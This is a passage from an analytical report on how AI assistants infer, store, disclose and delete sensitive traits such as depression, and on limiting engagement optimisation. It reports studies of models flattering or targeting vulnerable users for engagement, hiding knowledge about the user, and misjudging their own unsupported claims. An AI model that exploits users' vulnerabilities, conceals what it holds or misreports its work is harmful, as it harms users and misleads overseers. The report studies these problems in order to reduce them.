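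The best evidence on that risk comes from a German trial of online depression screening. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 948 people who had screened positive but had no recent diagnosis or treatment. The trial had randomly assigned them to receive a standard message about the result, a message tailored to their symptoms and concerns, or no result.

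Most of the harms the researchers looked for, including misdiagnosis and worsening depression, were no more common among people who received a result. After one month, however, suicidal thoughts had worsened in 12.3% of those who got the standard message, compared with 6.4% of those who got no result. The rate for the tailored message, 8.1%, was not significantly different from that for no result. At six months, neither message differed significantly from no result. The one-month finding could be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons and only this one was significant. But the trial's earlier results gave no sign that learning the result led people to get treatment or made them less depressed.

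These participants had just completed a questionnaire about their symptoms. Alice might have asked only for help with an email, so hearing a suspected diagnosis could shock her more, and the diagnosis would probably be less accurate. An assistant would do better to mention the poor sleep, ask how she is and offer help, and to let her see any stored inference if she wants to.

The request could also reveal the inference to other people, such as colleagues who see it while she is sharing her screen at work. A notice that says only "You have memories to review" is safer, as long as everyone gets one regularly, whatever the memories contain.

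Consent is most meaningful when the assistant is about to pass the information on, because Alice can then see the exact words, the recipient and the purpose. If she chooses to leave out a sentence about her mental health, the clinic should receive an ordinary booking, without a note that she declined to share it, because the note would reveal much of what she wanted to keep private. Asking whether the company may tell advertisers that she seems depressed would do more harm than good, since the question could distress her and she has little to gain from agreeing.

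### When the user is attached to the chatbot

People can feel pressure from a chatbot even when they know it is software. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk over several weeks to Day, a companion chatbot the researchers had built. One participant stopped teasing Day because it felt like being mean to someone, and another thought she had hurt its feelings and needed to make up for it.

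If an AI companion asks Alice whether it may remember her bad nights, she may say yes because she doesn't want to disappoint it. The request should therefore appear on an ordinary settings screen, not in the character's voice, and refusing should be as easy as accepting. Even then, a dependent user could find it very hard to refuse if the companion would forget a year of conversations as a result.

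After the conversations, Yun and colleagues showed participants Day's profile of them, its memories and its conversation goals. One profile described deep-seated guilt and anxiety, and one of Day's goals for that person was to explore where the guilt came from. Twelve participants wanted more control, such as being able to tell Day not to dig so deep when they were tired. One woman said the disclosure made her see Day as "the mastermind of our conversation". One man said he would rather not know how it worked, because he would keep looking for hooks.

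Yun and colleagues recommend letting people see this information when they ask. This respects users who would rather not know, but the most attached users may be among those who never ask. A company could show the details only on request and still tell everyone, in one sentence, that the companion keeps a psychological profile and uses it to steer conversations.

### What a useful disclosure contains

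A disclosure should give Alice enough information to judge whether an inference is true and what might happen because of it. The table compares what a good disclosure might contain with what she could learn by asking the assistant, "What do you know about me?"

| Part | A useful disclosure | The assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | "Possible depressive episode. You didn't tell us this; we inferred it." | May omit it, or include something the system doesn't hold |
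| Evidence | Dated links to her messages about sleep, friends and work | May cite messages, but not necessarily all those the system used |
| Confidence | "Weak: about one in three people we flag has these symptoms." | May give a percentage that nobody has checked |
| Uses | "Makes replies more careful. Never used for advertising." | May not know what other systems do |
| Recipients and retention | "Nobody outside the company. Deleted on 31 January." | May repeat a general policy |

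Showing users the evidence for an inference is especially important, because participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study used it to work out why an inference was wrong and whether to correct or restrict it. The probe-based dashboard described earlier showed a trait and a percentage, but a user who saw "low socioeconomic status, 80%" would have to guess which of their words had led to it. The confidence figure should come from testing the system on people whose condition is known, not from the model's own estimate.

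In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) argue that every stored claim should carry a label showing whether the user stated it, the system inferred it from identified evidence, or the system generated it without evidence. In a small pilot, they had 12 models maintain profiles of two invented users through eight rounds of conversation. They found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because a later message contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 kept the claim that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The researchers had told the models to retain earlier entries, which probably made withdrawals less likely. If the profile had shown dated evidence for the claim, the user could at least have spotted the error.

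People also need to know when a system uses an inference. A participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) complained that the system showed the updated memory but not which memory it had used. If Alice gets an unusually gentle reply about a deadline, she can't tell from a list of memories whether the system replied that way because it suspects she is depressed.

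### Asking the assistant what it knows

OpenAI tells users that they can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them. When OpenAI introduced its newer memory system, it suggested doing this to get more detail than the memory summary provides. Users can then ask about one subject without reading everything. But the model generates its answer like any other text, so the answer may be wrong, and the chat model may have no access to what an advertising or age-prediction system has inferred.

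Sun and colleagues' main experiment shows how much the wording of the question matters. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked the models to do tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. Another model, whose judgements closely matched a human annotator's, checked the models' claims about these people. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims lacked adequate support. The rate was highest for describing a home (57.8%), a task that almost forces a model to invent details, and lowest for choosing a gift (27.0%).

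The models' assessments of their own claims were unreliable. Qwen3-8B labelled 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, while the outside judge labelled 48.7% as unsupported. Kimi-K2.5 was too strict, labelling 58.2% as unsupported compared with the judge's 43.1%. Across the 12 models, those that labelled the fewest claims as unsupported tended to make the most unsupported claims, but the relationship is uncertain because the sample is so small.

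The models did much better when the researchers asked them to list everything they could infer from the three facts and give their evidence. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences incorrect. Alice should therefore ask, "What have you inferred about me, and from which messages?" But an accurate list can still be incomplete. The same models made unsupported assumptions in other tasks, so a later reply could rest on an assumption that the list didn't mention.

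A model can also withhold information about the user. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies models that keep the user's gender secret, and tests them with direct questions such as "What gender do you have on file for me?" The set-up is artificial and isn't evidence that commercial assistants hide such information, but it shows why an auditor can't treat a model's denial as proof that it has none. A company should base the disclosure on its stored records and its logs of how it used them, not only on the assistant's answers. The assistant can then help Alice understand the disclosure.

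### Who should bear the work

Even excellent disclosures could give users too much to review. If Alice spent ten seconds on each of the 411 inferences that Monteiro and colleagues' tool typically produced, she would need more than an hour, and the tool had read only part of each person's history. She would probably start accepting everything. Someone in a depressive episode would have even less energy for reviewing inferences. If something went wrong, the company could then point to the user's consent, although it had designed the system and knew far more about the risks.

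Standing preferences would reduce how often users have to answer consent requests. For example, a user could let the assistant remember their interests but require it to ask before keeping anything about their health or relationships. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that such rules lose some of the context that people care about, and that asking permission for every action by an outside tool could overwhelm users. It would make sense to ask individually only in the few cases where the answer matters most, such as before sending a health inference to someone new.

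Some uses should be banned even if the user consents to them. Suppose a company wants to time subscription offers for evenings when Alice seems most depressed. The offers work better then because her judgement is impaired, and the same impairment could lead her to click "accept" on even a clearer consent form. A ban would also spare her from having to read about the practice and refuse it.

The objection to such bans is that they override people who know what they want. Monteiro and colleagues found that comfort varied so much within each category of inference that banning whole categories would restrict too much. For example, someone with recurrent depression may want an assistant to watch for early signs and alert a partner. A ban on inferring depression would prevent this, while a ban on using suspected depression to sell things would still allow it. Consent is better suited to uses that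 some reasonable people would welcome and others would refuse, such as remembering a low mood or telling a clinic about it. It is a weak justification for uses that are profitable mainly because the user is unwell.

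## Deleting inferences and limiting how they are made and used

People can also change their minds about what they let an assistant keep. Suppose Alice finds the memory "has anxiety" in ChatGPT. ChatGPT inferred this from three messages: a request for breathing exercises before a presentation, a remark about lying awake, and a question about how to make an email sound less nervous. Deleting the memory removes it from her list, but OpenAI may still hold those messages and anything its systems derived from the memory, and ChatGPT can make the same inference again.

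### What one deletion leaves behind

OpenAI tells users who want to remove a remembered detail to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, saved files, and connected apps such as Gmail. The chats may also contain replies that ChatGPT wrote while it had the memory. If one of them begins "since you get anxious", ChatGPT could treat it as new evidence of anxiety when it writes a later summary.

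OpenAI's list doesn't mention advertising records. If Alice lets ChatGPT use memories to choose her ads, the advertising system might already have put her in a group of people who buy sleep aids, and deleting the memory wouldn't necessarily remove her from it.

Data is harder still to delete once it has been used for training. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal obligations, and chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Anthropic doesn't use deleted chats to train future Claude models, but according to its *How long do you store my data?*, those chats remain in models it has already trained and in training runs under way. A model trained on Alice's chat probably couldn't report that she is anxious, but the chat still slightly changed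 its weights.

European users can demand erasure, but even complete erasure wouldn't prevent a new inference. If Alice asks for breathing exercises again next week, the model can make the same inference from that message and a few others.

### Deletion that follows the links

A system could delete more thoroughly if it recorded which messages each conclusion came from and what it later based on that conclusion. If Alice deleted "has anxiety", it could then remove the line in her summary about preferring reassurance, take her out of the advertising group, and stop using its own replies about anxiety as evidence. It could also show her the three original messages, but it shouldn't delete them automatically, because she may want to keep the breathing exercises.

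If she deleted one of the messages instead, the system would have to reconsider the conclusion. Suppose the three messages are as informative as the three cues in the earlier example, whose ratios of 3, 2 and 2 raised a probability of 10% to 57%. Without the strongest cue, the odds are

1/9 × 2 × 2 = 4/9

That is a probability of about 31%. If she deleted one of the weaker cues instead, it would be 40%. Either way, a system that kept only conclusions more likely than not would drop "has anxiety".

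Language models don't normally keep such calculations, so a practical system would delete every conclusion that used the message and rebuild what it could from the rest. This takes more computing and could lose a memory Alice valued, such as her job title, if she mentioned it only in that message.

Some of the necessary links already exist. Exported ChatGPT data contained enough information for Dash and colleagues to trace each memory to the message that triggered it, although OpenAI said when it introduced memory that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". ChatGPT now also shows users some of the past chats behind a personalised answer.

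In Claude's older memory design, as Anthropic described it in August 2026, Claude kept a summary of the user's chats. When the user deleted a chat, Claude updated the summary within 24 hours to leave that chat out. The current design saves individual topics during the conversation, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that deleting a chat no longer removes the memories made from it. This makes memories available sooner and lets users edit each topic, but Alice would now have to delete the chat and the memory separately.

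### An instruction not to infer it again

Alice might prefer to tell the assistant never to conclude that she has anxiety. To obey in later conversations, the system would have to store that instruction, which itself suggests that she has anxiety or that the system once thought so. Replacing "anxiety" with a scrambled code wouldn't hide it from the company, which could scramble a list of common diagnoses the same way and look for a match.

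The system would also have to check every new memory for signs of anxiety, including indirect ones such as "prefers gentle feedback". It would therefore briefly make the inference in order to block it.

A broader instruction reveals less about the user. If Alice asks the system to keep nothing about her health, the record doesn't show which condition she has in mind. A default that applies to everyone reveals nothing about her. Claude, for example, doesn't store information about topics such as health, religion, politics or gender identity by default. If the user opts in, it shows a notice each time it saves such information, and it deletes that information if the user later turns the setting off. It never saves some kinds of information, such as criminal history and immigration status, even on request.

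This default makes some people repeat themselves. People also can't choose topic by topic, so someone who wants Claude to remember their epilepsy has to allow the other sensitive topics too. Google chose the opposite approach for Gemini. If memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

### What the settings do in four assistants

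The table compares the companies' consumer products, using the instructions they published for users in 2026.

| | Deleting a chat | Deleting a memory | Switching memory off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Removes it from view at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with exceptions; saved memories and files remain | Stops its use in personalisation; the original chat remains, and logs may remain for up to 30 days | Leaves the chats, from which ChatGPT can rebuild memories later; limited safety uses continue |
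| Gemini | Stops personalisation from that chat; chats that human reviewers have seen remain for up to three years | Removes it from the memory summary; the original chat remains | Leaves the chats, which expire after 18 months by default |
| Claude | Removes it from view at once and from storage within 30 days, with exceptions; memories remain | Removes it from later conversations; the original chat remains | "Pause" keeps memories but doesn't use them; "Reset" permanently deletes them all |
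| Meta AI | Removes it from the user's history; no retention period given | Meta AI may still mention the detail if the user discussed it recently | Not covered in the deletion instructions |

Meta's instructions are the least informative. Meta tells users that they will no longer see deleted chats but doesn't say when it erases its own copies. It also warns that the assistant may still refer to a deleted memory, without specifying for how long.

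Gemini users can change the 18-month limit to three months, 36 months or no limit. They can also turn off the "Keep activity" setting, after which Google keeps new chats for 72 hours. Neither choice affects chats that reviewers have already seen, because Google has disconnected those from the user's account. Disconnecting a chat makes it harder to link to Alice, but she also can't find it to delete it.

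Exceptions to deletion rules can let an inference outlast the conversation it came from. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company can keep the messages for up to two years and the safety classification scores for up to seven. Once the messages are deleted, there may be no way to check the scores against them for the remaining five years. This applies only to flagged chats, but it shows why a company needs separate retention rules for messages and inferences.

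### Removing identifiers and rewriting messages

*When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, advises people, as an easy first step, to remove personal information from their prompts or rephrase them. Removing names can protect Alice if the company later passes her messages to someone else, though redacted histories still reveal traits such as country and gender. Removing names does little to stop the company from profiling her, because she is logged in and her account already identifies her.

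Dash and colleagues designed Attribution Shield, a tool that rewrites messages to make them less personal. In one of its training examples, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting.

The success rate of over 94% is based on about 36 messages. The researchers showed GPT-4o each original beside its rewritten version and asked which attributed less to the user's own actions. GPT-4o chose the rewrite 94.4% of the time when a fine-tuned version of the tool produced it, and every time when the tool had only seen examples in its prompt. When two of the researchers judged the same messages, they preferred the fine-tuned version's rewrites in 100% of cases and the other version's in 95.8%.

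A rewritten message can win this comparison and still reveal the trait. Most people who ask how to quit cannabis are probably asking for themselves, even if they leave out the word "I". The test didn't check whether ChatGPT would save a memory from the rewritten message, or whether another model could infer the trait from it. It also used messages that had triggered a memory at the start of a conversation, so it can't show what happens when weak cues accumulate over hundreds of rewritten messages.

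The researchers measured usefulness by comparing the meaning of ChatGPT's new answers with that of its original answer. Resending the original message without the earlier conversation gave a similarity score of 0.79. Rewritten messages scored 0.57 with the fine-tuned version and 0.63 with the other. The researchers judged that 87% and 91% of these messages, respectively, had kept their usefulness.

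Scoring answers by similarity of meaning can miss the difference that matters most. Two answers about diabetes may score as similar even if only one advises the user to see a doctor that day. In one of the paper's examples, a woman gave her age, weight, symptoms and a high blood-sugar result, and asked whether she might have diabetes. One version of the tool kept the symptoms and test result but dropped her age and weight, which affect the risk. The fine-tuned version asked whether the "user" could have diabetes based on their symptoms without saying what the symptoms were, which made the message more private but impossible to answer usefully.

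The rewriting software also has to read the original. Dash and colleagues used models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, which are too large for most phones, and ran them on their institute's servers. If the assistant's own company ran the tool, rewriting could keep a detail out of Alice's memories, but the company would still have access to it.

### Private modes and who can read the messages

A temporary chat mainly limits what the company stores. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says a temporary chat creates no memories but can use existing ones unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before starting. Alice could open a temporary chat and still get answers influenced by the memory "has anxiety".

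Apple and Meta offer modes that are also meant to keep the company from reading the conversation.

| Mode | Who can read the messages | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat | The user and OpenAI | A copy for up to 30 days |
| Gemini temporary chat | The user and Google, including human reviewers for safety | A copy for 72 hours |
| Apple, on the device | The user | Nothing, because the request stays on the device |
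| Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for requests the device can't handle | The user; Apple says it has no access | Nothing after answering, according to Apple |
| Meta's Incognito Chat | The user; Meta says it has no access | Nothing after the session, according to Meta |

Apple's protections stop applying if the user chooses to pass a request to ChatGPT, as Axios notes.

Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app in May. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a server that the hardware isolates so that even the server's operator shouldn't be able to read what is inside. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes the process roughly as follows:

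1. Alice's phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying her.
2. An outside company relays her connection, so Meta doesn't see her IP address.
3. The phone checks a signed report of the software running on the isolated server against a public log kept by another company, Cloudflare.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts her message with a key that only it and the isolated server hold.
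5. The server answers, and loses access to the messages when the session ends.

The relay company can see Alice's IP address but can't read her message. Meta can see that an encrypted request has arrived, but not who sent it or what it contains. Some models inside the system may classify messages, and Meta has designed the system to hide the size of the traffic to those models because it might reveal the result. In principle, a distress classifier could therefore change the reply without Meta learning that it had flagged anyone.

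Outside reviews give reasons for both confidence and doubt. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) gives the results of a security and privacy assessment that Meta commissioned, but the assessment covered an earlier service for summarising WhatsApp messages. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public log in May and found that 30 were still in their initial state and 10 had never been initialised. This raises doubt about whether the outside check was working, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats. Meta also acknowledges that the memory on its graphics chips and some connections between the chips are unencrypted, but argues that their speed and packaging make interception difficult.

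The privacy makes the mode less convenient, because closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and Alice has to explain her situation again next time. Quartz (2026) reported that at launch the mode accepted only text and would decline or redirect some kinds of questions.

Private chats also make oversight harder. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise an assistant when even its company can't see what people asked. If the model learned to flatter anxious users, Meta couldn't find out by reading their chats. Researchers would have to rely on test conversations or on users who volunteered theirs. An isolated server hides Alice's anxiety from the company, but the model can still infer and exploit it during the session.

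### Separate stores and expiry dates

Alice may want the assistant to take her anxiety into account when she asks about sleep, but not when she drafts a job application. Separate memory stores allow this, as long as the company doesn't let the assistant use memories from one store elsewhere. In August 2026, each Claude project had its own memory. By November, Claude could also use a project's memories in chats outside projects, unless the user turned off "Use account memory" for that project.

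Claude has a stricter rule for linked financial accounts. Anthropic designed it not to save anything to memory from a chat that used them, and not to search that chat later. The same rule could apply to chats that use medical records, and users wouldn't have to decide in advance which conversations were sensitive. But it wouldn't cover conversations like Alice's, because she revealed her anxiety without connecting any records.

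Expiry dates help people who never review their settings. *When your AI knows you better than anyone* suggests that conversation histories could be deleted automatically after three months, far sooner than Gemini's default of 18 months. But deleting old chats doesn't help much if the conclusions drawn from them remain, as they do in Claude's consumer version.

Some organisations that use Claude set their own retention period, and Anthropic then deletes any memory outside projects that hasn't been updated for that long. An inference that the assistant keeps updating might never expire under this rule. It would be safer to count from when the user last said something relevant, and to delete an inference no later than the messages it came from. The right period also depends on the inference. A note about a bad mood could expire after a day, but deleting a record of a penicillin allergy without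 asking the user could be dangerous.

### Limits on who may use an inference

A company can also keep an inference but forbid certain uses of it. For example, Google doesn't currently use Gemini chats to show advertisements, and promises to tell users clearly if that changes. Users lose almost nothing under this policy, but Google can change it at any time, so a legal ban would protect them more reliably.

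When an assistant flags a user as possibly distressed, the narrowest useful permission is to let that flag influence only the safety response. OpenAI's safety summaries, which are temporary notes about earlier warning signs, come fairly close to this. They also don't seem to make answers much worse for other users. OpenAI reported in May that, in its tests of ordinary conversations, people had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries.

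A stricter version would block the advertising and engagement systems from reading the flag, record every system that reads it, and delete it once the danger had passed. But deletion could destroy the evidence if the assistant had ignored a suicidal user. The company could keep a sealed copy for investigators, but a sensitive record about Alice would then still exist.

### What each control costs and how to check it

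Most of these controls don't stop the model from inferring Alice's anxiety while it writes a reply. The main exception is rewriting, which can remove the cue before the model receives it.

| Control | Where it reaches | Cost to the user | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion that follows links | Memories, summaries and any linked company profile | May remove other useful memories | Plant an invented fact in a test account, delete its source, then request the account's data |
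| Default against storing sensitive topics | Memories and summaries | Repeating health needs | Mention a condition in test chats and look for it in memory |
| Removing identifiers | Copies that the company shares | Usually small | Ask a model to infer traits from the redacted text |
| Rewriting messages | Model activity and everything stored later | Less specific answers | Ask a model to infer traits from a long rewritten history |
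| Processing on the device | Model activity and records at the company | Fewer tasks possible without a server | Record what the device sends |
| Isolated server | Memories, summaries and profiles at the company | Little continuity between sessions | Inspect the software and compare it with the public log |
| Separate stores | Memories and summaries | Missing context in other chats | Plant a fact in one store and test for it in another |
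| Expiry dates | Whichever records have a date | Repeating lasting facts | Request the account's data after the date |
| Ban on a recipient | Company profiles | Less relevant advertisements, if the ban covers advertisers | Compare what matched accounts see |
| Safety-only flag | Safety records | Small if flags are accurate | Inspect the company's log of which systems read the flag |

Outside testers can more easily prove that a control has failed than that it works. If an invented fact reappears after a tester deletes it, the deletion was incomplete. But a fact missing from the exported data may still exist in an advertising system that the export doesn't cover. An auditor with access to the company's systems could settle the question by planting the same fact and searching every data store for it, including those that hold safety scores and advertising groups.

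## Limiting engagement optimisation and testing for its harms

An auditor could search every data store at OpenAI, find nothing about Alice, and still not know how ChatGPT responds when she sounds lonely. Suppose she opens an unpersonalised temporary chat and writes that her sister has invited her to dinner, but she would rather stay in and talk to ChatGPT because nobody else listens. The model has no memories of her and will save none, but it can still detect loneliness in her message. If people who wrote this way during training rewarded agreement, the model may have learned to tell her to stay in.

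Privacy controls limit what information a company holds about Alice, so they can't fix the harms of engagement optimisation. The company has to change what it trains and selects its models for, and someone has to test whether the change reduced those harms.

### Removing approval and return visits

The most direct change is to stop training on thumbs up, continued conversations and return visits. This would remove the incentive that produced targeting in Williams and colleagues' simulations, but it would also discard useful information. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. A company could train on complaints but not praise, though a model can also avoid complaints by agreeing with everyone.

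There is some reason to distrust high user ratings as a sign that a conversation was good for the user. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of disempowerment, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude and found that those with more potential to disempower the user tended to receive higher approval ratings.

Approval can also shape a model that isn't trained on users' ratings. Annotators may prefer the warmer of two answers, and managers may release whichever version brings more people back. A promise not to optimise for engagement therefore has to cover release decisions and system prompts as well as training.

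### Rewarding longer-term welfare

A company could instead ask a sample of users every month how they are sleeping, how often they see friends, and whether they are glad of the time they spent with the assistant. It could train a classifier to predict these answers from conversations and use the predictions as part of the reward. A reply that pleased Alice tonight but left her lonelier in a month would score badly.

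Such predictions can be badly wrong. When Li and colleagues first tried their return-visit classifier on new experiments, its raw score got the direction of the difference wrong in all 22 comparisons between models of different capability tiers. Their full method got all 22 right because they had calibrated it against earlier A/B tests, which took only days. Calibrating predictions of welfare could be harder, because welfare can take months to change and the people who answer surveys may not be typical. A model could also learn to improve survey answers without improving users' welfare, for example by constantly telling users how much progress they have made.

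Optimising for average welfare would permit targeting of a minority of users, even if welfare were measured perfectly. If a new version improved welfare by 0.01 points for 98% of users and reduced it by 0.3 points for the other 2%, the average would still rise by about 0.004.

### Limiting harm in every group

To prevent gains for most users from outweighing harm to a few, a company could set a limit that applies to each group separately:

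maximise R(θ), subject to H_g(θ) ≤ c for every group g

Here θ is the model's weights, R is the average benefit to users, H_g is the extra rate of harm in group g compared with a safe reference version, and c is the limit. The earlier invented example, in which 2% of users reward answers that harm them, shows the effect of this limit. Suppose the harmful answer injures 30% of the gameable users who receive it, and the safe answer injures nobody.

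| Policy | Average rating | Harm across all users | Harm among the gameable 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.600 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful only to gameable users | 0.606 | 0.6% | 30% |

The second policy has the higher rating and meets a 1% limit on average harm, but it fails a 1% limit on harm within each group.

Training can enforce the limit by subtracting a penalty, λ_g × H_g, for each group, and adjusting its weight after every round:

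λ_g ← max(0, λ_g + η(H_g − c))

The weight λ_g grows while harm in the group exceeds the limit and shrinks when harm falls below it, and η sets how fast it changes. In the example, targeting raises the average rating by 0.006 and harm among gameable users by 0.30. Targeting stops being worthwhile once the weight for these users passes 0.02, because at that weight the penalty (0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006) equals the gain in rating.

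This method protects only the groups somebody has defined. If the company grouped people by age, and 2% of every age group were gameable, it would measure 0.6% harm in each group and approve the targeted policy. The limit also applies only to harm the company can measure.

A company could meet the limit by excluding a group of users. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, notes that Character.AI banned open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025. A ban may be reasonable for children if the age checks work, but excluding lonely adults would take away support that some of them value.

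### Changing one detail at a time

A tester can test for targeting by sending the same request with and without a sign of vulnerability. One version of Alice's message might mention only the dinner invitation and her wish to stay in. A second would add that nobody else listens to her. A third would instead add an irrelevant sentence about the restaurant, to check whether any extra detail changes the answer.

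A model's answers to the same message vary, so the tester should send each version many times and have reviewers grade the replies without seeing the messages. If the reviewers find harmful advice in 10 of 200 replies to the plain version and 40 of 200 replies to the lonely version, the gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 21. If the gap was 3 points before the latest round of training, that round probably added about 12 points.

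The reviewers should grade harm, because a difference between replies can be beneficial. An assistant that notices Alice's loneliness and gently encourages her to go is responding to the same cue as one that exploits her loneliness. The test should include hints of vulnerability and outright statements of it, because the larger models that Eshuijs and colleagues trained responded differently to the two. Testers can place the cue in the current message in one run and in a stored memory in another. If the gap appears when the memory is empty, deleting memories won't close it.

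Paired tests detect only responses to the cues that testers think of. Reading ordinary conversations could reveal others, but random sampling is a poor way to find rare harm. If a model harms 2% of users, the chance that 100 random users include none of them is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. A reviewer would need 149 users for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, the harm might appear in only a tenth of that person's conversations. A reviewer who read one conversation from each of 100 users would then have an 82% chance of seeing no harm at all.

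Choosing informative cases works better than picking them at random, at least for predicting engagement. Li and colleagues had a language model pick moments in conversations when the next answer could make a difference to the user. With 100 such cases, their method predicted A/B results with an F1 score of 66.3%, compared with 32.4% for 100 random cases. Continuing 250 chosen conversations for three simulated turns worked slightly better than scoring 5,000 cases once (79.8% and 77.6%). These results were exploratory, but a safety team could use the same approach to choose moments when a user seems to be deciding whether to see a friend, stop a medicine or log off.

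### Following people for weeks

Dependence develops over many conversations, so neither method can show whether a version of the assistant causes it. Testing that requires a trial that randomly assigns people to versions and measures their dependence, sleep and social contact before they start, after several weeks, and again later. The trial should also include a group that doesn't use the assistant, which the trial by Fang and colleagues lacked.

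Researchers should group participants by answers given at the start of the trial, not by how much they use the assistant during it, because the assistant may have changed how much they use it. They should also report how many participants got much worse, because an average can hide these cases.

Such trials have to be large because some vulnerable people will get worse whatever assistant they use. If none of 300 people in a group came to harm, researchers could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. But if 10% of the group would deteriorate anyway, a trial would need about 15,000 members of that group in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11%. If the group made up 2% of users, random recruitment would require 750,000 people per arm. OpenAI or Meta could run a test of that size, but few universities could.

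### What OpenAI has measured

In May 2025, after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It was also adding sycophancy tests to its release process, but its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of that process. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an OpenAI essay, promised more tests of behaviour that could affect people emotionally.

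Results followed in October 2025, when OpenAI reported three comparisons for conversations that suggested emotional reliance.

| Measurement | Compared with | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 from August | 97% of answers complied with OpenAI's guidelines, up from 50% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 answers | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired answers |
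| Estimate from real traffic | GPT-5 from August | About 80% fewer answers that fell short of the guidelines |

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the 97% suggests, even against an older model. The comparisons used different baselines, so the results don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI wrote the guidelines and built the automated grader. It also chose conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, so 97% isn't the success rate in ordinary use.

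None of these figures measures whether users became less dependent. In one of OpenAI's sample answers, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers AI to people that they deserve connection with others too. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question might help the user think about their relationships, but it also invites another message. A grader who sees only the text can't tell which effect is stronger.

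OpenAI has since made testing for emotional reliance part of its standard review before release, according to its *GPT-5.1 System Card*. In the test, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes, a language model checks whether an answer contains anything that OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment disallow. An answer can therefore pass without doing the user any good.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the September 2026 model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance among under-18s, although the largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, so they don't show what happens when the age-prediction system mistakes a teenager for an adult, as it did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

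ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*. These reminders may miss many dependent users, since session length did not distinguish them from other users in the survey by Milton and colleagues.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, forbids them to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the approved answer is that the free plan may be enough. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says OpenAI intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

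The word "non-beneficial" in the Model Spec leaves OpenAI to decide which time counts as beneficial. The Spec covers only the model, not the whole product, so even if every candidate version followed it perfectly, OpenAI could still release the one that brought the most people back.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. By that standard, ChatGPT could remind Alice that she might enjoy seeing her sister, then leave the choice to her. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. This matters for emotional dependence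 because it is often unclear whether another hour of conversation helps.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company usually writes the document up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. To measure the gap, it has published tests that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. So few examples are unlikely to reveal a model that behaves differently with 2% of users.

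Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Claude may give people emotional support while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. The standard is sensible but hard to test, because a dependent user may endorse the reliance now and regret it a year later.

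*Who's in Charge?* provides the closest large measurement of Claude's behaviour. It found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The study looked at distorted beliefs, values and actions, so the figure isn't a rate of emotional dependence. It also counts conversations rather than people, so a few heavy users could face a much higher risk than average if the affected conversations were concentrated among them.

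### Benchmarks of companionship

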